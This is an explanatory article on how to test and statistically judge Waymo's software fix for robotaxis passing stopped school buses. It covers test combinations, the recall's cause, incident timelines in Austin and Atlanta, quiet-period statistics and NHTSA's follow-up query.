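- the direction the car comes from (ahead, behind, left or right);
- the road (two lanes, four lanes, or divided by a median);
- the signals (off, red lights only, or lights and stop arm);
- the children (in view or hidden);
- the other cars (waiting or passing the bus).

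That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. Engineers can cover every pair of values in about a dozen tests, but those tests could miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

The tests with the signals off matter as much as the others. A car that never drove around a stopped bus would pass every other test but would get stuck behind every bus parked at the curb.

**Scenario types.** A developer can also start from many crash reports, using each crash type that Espeland's team counted in the federal file as a template. For "car runs forward into a stationary object", the developer takes the objects from the reports and varies the speed and lighting.

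Types drawn from crash reports leave out failures that haven't yet caused a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault it found in how its cars behaved around school buses, so a developer who built tests only from crash reports would have had no reason to include a stopped school bus.

### When a simulator or test track is necessary

Records are enough to write a test, but somebody has to run the software to get a result. If the new version behaves differently from the old one, the bus, the children and the other cars have to respond to it. They can't do that in a recording, so the test needs a simulator or a test track.

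Running the 144 combinations on a track would take 24 hours at ten minutes each. A simulator could run them much faster and repeat them for every release, but a simulated bus in low sun may not look like a real one to the software.

The post-mortem provides the requirement and the positions, speeds and timing for the test. It also provides a way to check the test, because the old software should fail it. If the old version waits behind the simulated bus, the test has left out whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version is little evidence that the fix worked.

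Track tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a car wrongly passes one bus in 1,000, a session with 100 staged encounters has a 90% chance of producing no failures. Tracks are better for testing conditions that engineers already suspect of causing failures.

### The cause that Waymo reported

Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 and, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traced the fault to features that keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to clear the path.

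These features predate the trouble, which began with a software release dated August 20, 2025. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. This may be the Atlanta incident, which happened the same day, but Waymo doesn't name the city, and NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped.

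A change to one part of the software had made an older part misbehave. Developers guard against this with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on every new release. Waymo might have had material for such a test, because Atlanta's schools had reported its cars passing buses since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the fix but doesn't describe the tests.

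Knowing the cause also helps engineers choose test variations. Viewers of the Atlanta video couldn't tell that the car was trying to get out of the way. Once engineers know this, they can add cases where the bus seems about to pull out, or where an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a bus. In the second case, two requirements conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority.

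### The Austin list and the date of the fix

The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* supports that average, giving the period as August 19 to November 14, or about 12.5 weeks.

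The district also pointed out that five of the violations came after November 5, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place, and concluded that the updates were not working as intended. But Waymo installed the fix gradually, from November 5 to November 17, and the last of the 19 videos dates from November 14. Some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The district had good reason to complain about Waymo's assurance, but its list can't show that the fix failed. To show that, an analyst would need the software version each car was running, which NHTSA later requested from Waymo.

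The recalled fault doesn't explain all the early incidents either. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between September 25 and November 14, but Austin and Atlanta had together reported 25 incidents by early December. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

### Incidents after the fix

More incidents followed. On December 1, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief, quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The car had plenty of time to detect the signals. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another incident on March 25, 2026.

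The best-documented case is from January 12, 2026. In NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), investigators set out the sequence:

1. A bus stopped on a road with two through lanes in each direction, turned on its red lights and extended its stop arms.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, the first vehicle to do so.
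3. Three other cars passed the bus.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises cars over a wireless link: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus.
6. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No."
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

This would look much like the recalled fault on a bus camera, since in both cases the car stops and then drives on too early. But the assistant's wrong answer is enough to explain what happened on January 12, without any mistake about priority vehicles. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

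Other incidents even look different. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) describes a December video in which the car drove past the bus and only then stopped briefly.

| Incident | What the record shows | Could the recalled fault explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, from May 2025 | Cars passed buses with stop arms out | Not before the August release |
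| Atlanta, September 22 | Car stopped, then drove around the bus | Yes |
| Austin, December 1 | Car passed after nearly a minute of flashing lights | Can't be determined |
| Austin, December video | Car passed the bus, then stopped briefly | It doesn't match Waymo's description |
| Austin, January 12 | Car stopped, then drove on after a wrong answer | Another explanation is enough |

Whether the fix worked therefore depends on its aim. It may have completely stopped cars from driving on to clear a path for the bus, but it did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. Parents and regulators care mainly about the illegal passing, but engineers need to distinguish the two problems, or they may spend months working on one that is already fixed.

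The January incident also calls for different tests, which can't be done by running the driving software alone in a simulator. Waymo could show remote assistants recorded clips of buses and count their wrong answers. It could also test what a car does when an assistant answers "No" while the car's cameras show an extended stop arm.

### How long a quiet period has to be

The formula for the chance of a run of miles without a failure, e<sup>−rn</sup>, also works for weeks if incidents happen independently. At Austin's rate of 1.5 incidents a week, the chance of two weeks without one is e<sup>−1.5 × 2</sup>, or about 5%, if nothing has changed. Two such weeks after a fix are therefore reasonable evidence that something has changed, but the 5% is not the chance that the fix failed.

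The analyst should choose the two-week period in advance. A school year has about 18 such periods, and even without a fix, there would be a 60% chance that at least one had no incidents. A company that waited for a quiet period could therefore probably claim success even if its fix had not worked.

The rate of 1.5 a week is uncertain because it comes from only 19 incidents. The true rate could plausibly have been as low as 0.9 a week, in which case two weeks without an incident would happen by chance about 16% of the time. Incidents may also cluster, for example at one awkward bus stop on a busy robotaxi route, which would make quiet spells more common.

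Showing that the rate has fallen is much easier than showing that the problem has almost gone. As with miles, the number of weeks without a failure needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the weekly rate the analyst wants to rule out.

| Claim about the rate of 1.5 a week | Clear school weeks needed |
|---|---|
| It has fallen | 2 |
| It has fallen by at least half | 4 |
| It has fallen by at least 90% | 20 |
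| It has fallen by at least 99% | 200 |

### The first weeks after the fix

School holidays can make a fix look better than it is. The district reported no incidents for the 16 days between November 14 and December 1, a period that included Thanksgiving. If incidents had continued at 1.5 a week, the chance of a 16-day gap would be about 3%. If the schools closed for the whole week of Thanksgiving, the gap contained only one week of school, and the chance rises to 22%. The next incident came on December 1, the first Monday after the holiday.

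A longer comparison is more useful. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by January 23, up from 19 in its November letter. Leaving out about three weeks of holidays, there were roughly 13 school weeks before the fix was complete and 6.5 after, so the rate fell from about 1.5 incidents a week to 0.6.

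If the fix had changed nothing, each incident would have had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period, which contains a third of the school weeks. The chance that four or fewer of the 23 would fall there by luck is about 8%. The fix probably helped, but these numbers don't prove it.

The later incidents also fit the idea that Waymo fixed one cause and left others. If all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came from Austin, the other seven Austin incidents had different causes. At that rate, an analyst should expect 3.5 incidents in a period half as long even if the fault were completely gone, which is close to the four that the district recorded. However, the numbers are small, and some of the 12 citations may have come from Atlanta.

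### NHTSA's recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. NHTSA plans to identify what caused those later incidents. Waymo responded, in a statement reported in Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

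Most of the incidents can come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell, because the period before the fix lasted only about 13 school weeks from the start of term, while the year after it had about 35. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents over the two periods. If 51 came after the fix, the rate fell from 3.8 per school week to 1.5, but if 90 did, it rose from 0.8 to 2.6.

The actual numbers are not public. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA marked the total as confidential. The public lists from Austin and Atlanta instead show most incidents before the fix, about 25 compared with about eight after it. If NHTSA's count includes all 25 early incidents, it must also include at least 26 later ones, so most of the later incidents would be missing from the public lists.

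### Reading Waymo's quiet period

Almost 33 weeks passed between the incident of March 25 and Waymo's statement in early November, but about 12 of them were summer holiday, which leaves about 21 school weeks. Aldis (2026), in *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts*, reports that classes resumed on August 18.

If Waymo's claim is complete, this is strong evidence of improvement. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had about 31 incidents in that time, and the chance of having none would be practically zero. Twenty-one weeks without an incident are also enough to conclude that the Austin rate had fallen by about 90%.

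However, a lack of citations doesn't show that no incidents occurred. A citation requires a camera on the bus, someone who reviews the footage, and an authority that issues the ticket, so cities without bus cameras could have many incidents and no citations. Waymo's first known event led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

The Austin school district introduced "hub" stops in August 2026, according to *New Austin ISD bus routes* (Shen, 2026). If each hub replaced several ordinary stops, cars had fewer chances to pass a bus illegally, and some of the drop in reported violations since August may have nothing to do with software.

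**Fleet growth.** A larger fleet should meet more buses, so a period without incidents is stronger evidence that the fix worked. The December 2025 recall covered 3,067 driving systems, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists 3,871 of the same generation in June. If encounters in Austin had also grown by 26%, the old fault would have produced about 1.9 incidents a week, and the chance of two weeks without one would have been only 2%. But Waymo also expanded to new cities such as Dallas, so encounters in Austin may have grown by less than the fleet did.

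The number of encounters with stopped school buses would be a much better measure of exposure than the number of cars. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer put these encounters at "thousands" a week across the country, which is too vague to calculate a rate.

Without encounter data, Waymo's comparison with human drivers is also unproven. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin district now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers. If that is a yearly total, it comes to about 190 per school week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week before the fix made up about 0.8% of them. Before the fix, then, its cars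 were worse than average if they made up less than 0.8% of the traffic that met stopped buses. That seems likely for a robotaxi fleet in a large city, but no public record gives the figure.

Waymo kept changing its software throughout the quiet period. The November 2025 release included other changes to behavior around school buses, and the company issued more recalls in 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes one that concerned police hand signals at intersections. Waymo finished that update on November 6, the day NHTSA opened its query. Waymo may also have retrained its remote assistants or changed the questions that cars send them. The quiet period can therefore support a claim about all these changes together, but not about the November 2025 fix alone.

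Twenty-one clear weeks spread over several software versions are also weaker evidence about the newest one, which may have been on the road for only a few days. The August 2025 release showed that a change elsewhere in the software can break behavior around school buses.

### Whether to keep driving while the evidence comes in

The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use to suspend service when recordings show its software breaking traffic laws.

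Suspending service would have protected the children, but Waymo couldn't have found out whether a fix worked if its cars never encountered a school bus. Koopman mentions another option, putting safety drivers in the cars. Waymo could then have counted how often a driver had to step in, at much less risk to the students.

### What would settle the question

In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), requesting, among other things, the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version in each incident, the role of remote assistance, and the results of any tests and simulations.

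With the encounter counts and software versions, an analyst could calculate a failure rate for each release without adjusting for holidays, bus routes or fleet size. If one version passed 10 buses illegally in 20,000 encounters and the next passed 2 in 40,000, the rate would have fallen by 90%. With the remote-assistance records, the analyst could also separate incidents like the one on January 12 from those in which the software made the mistake, and then check whether the recalled fault had come back.
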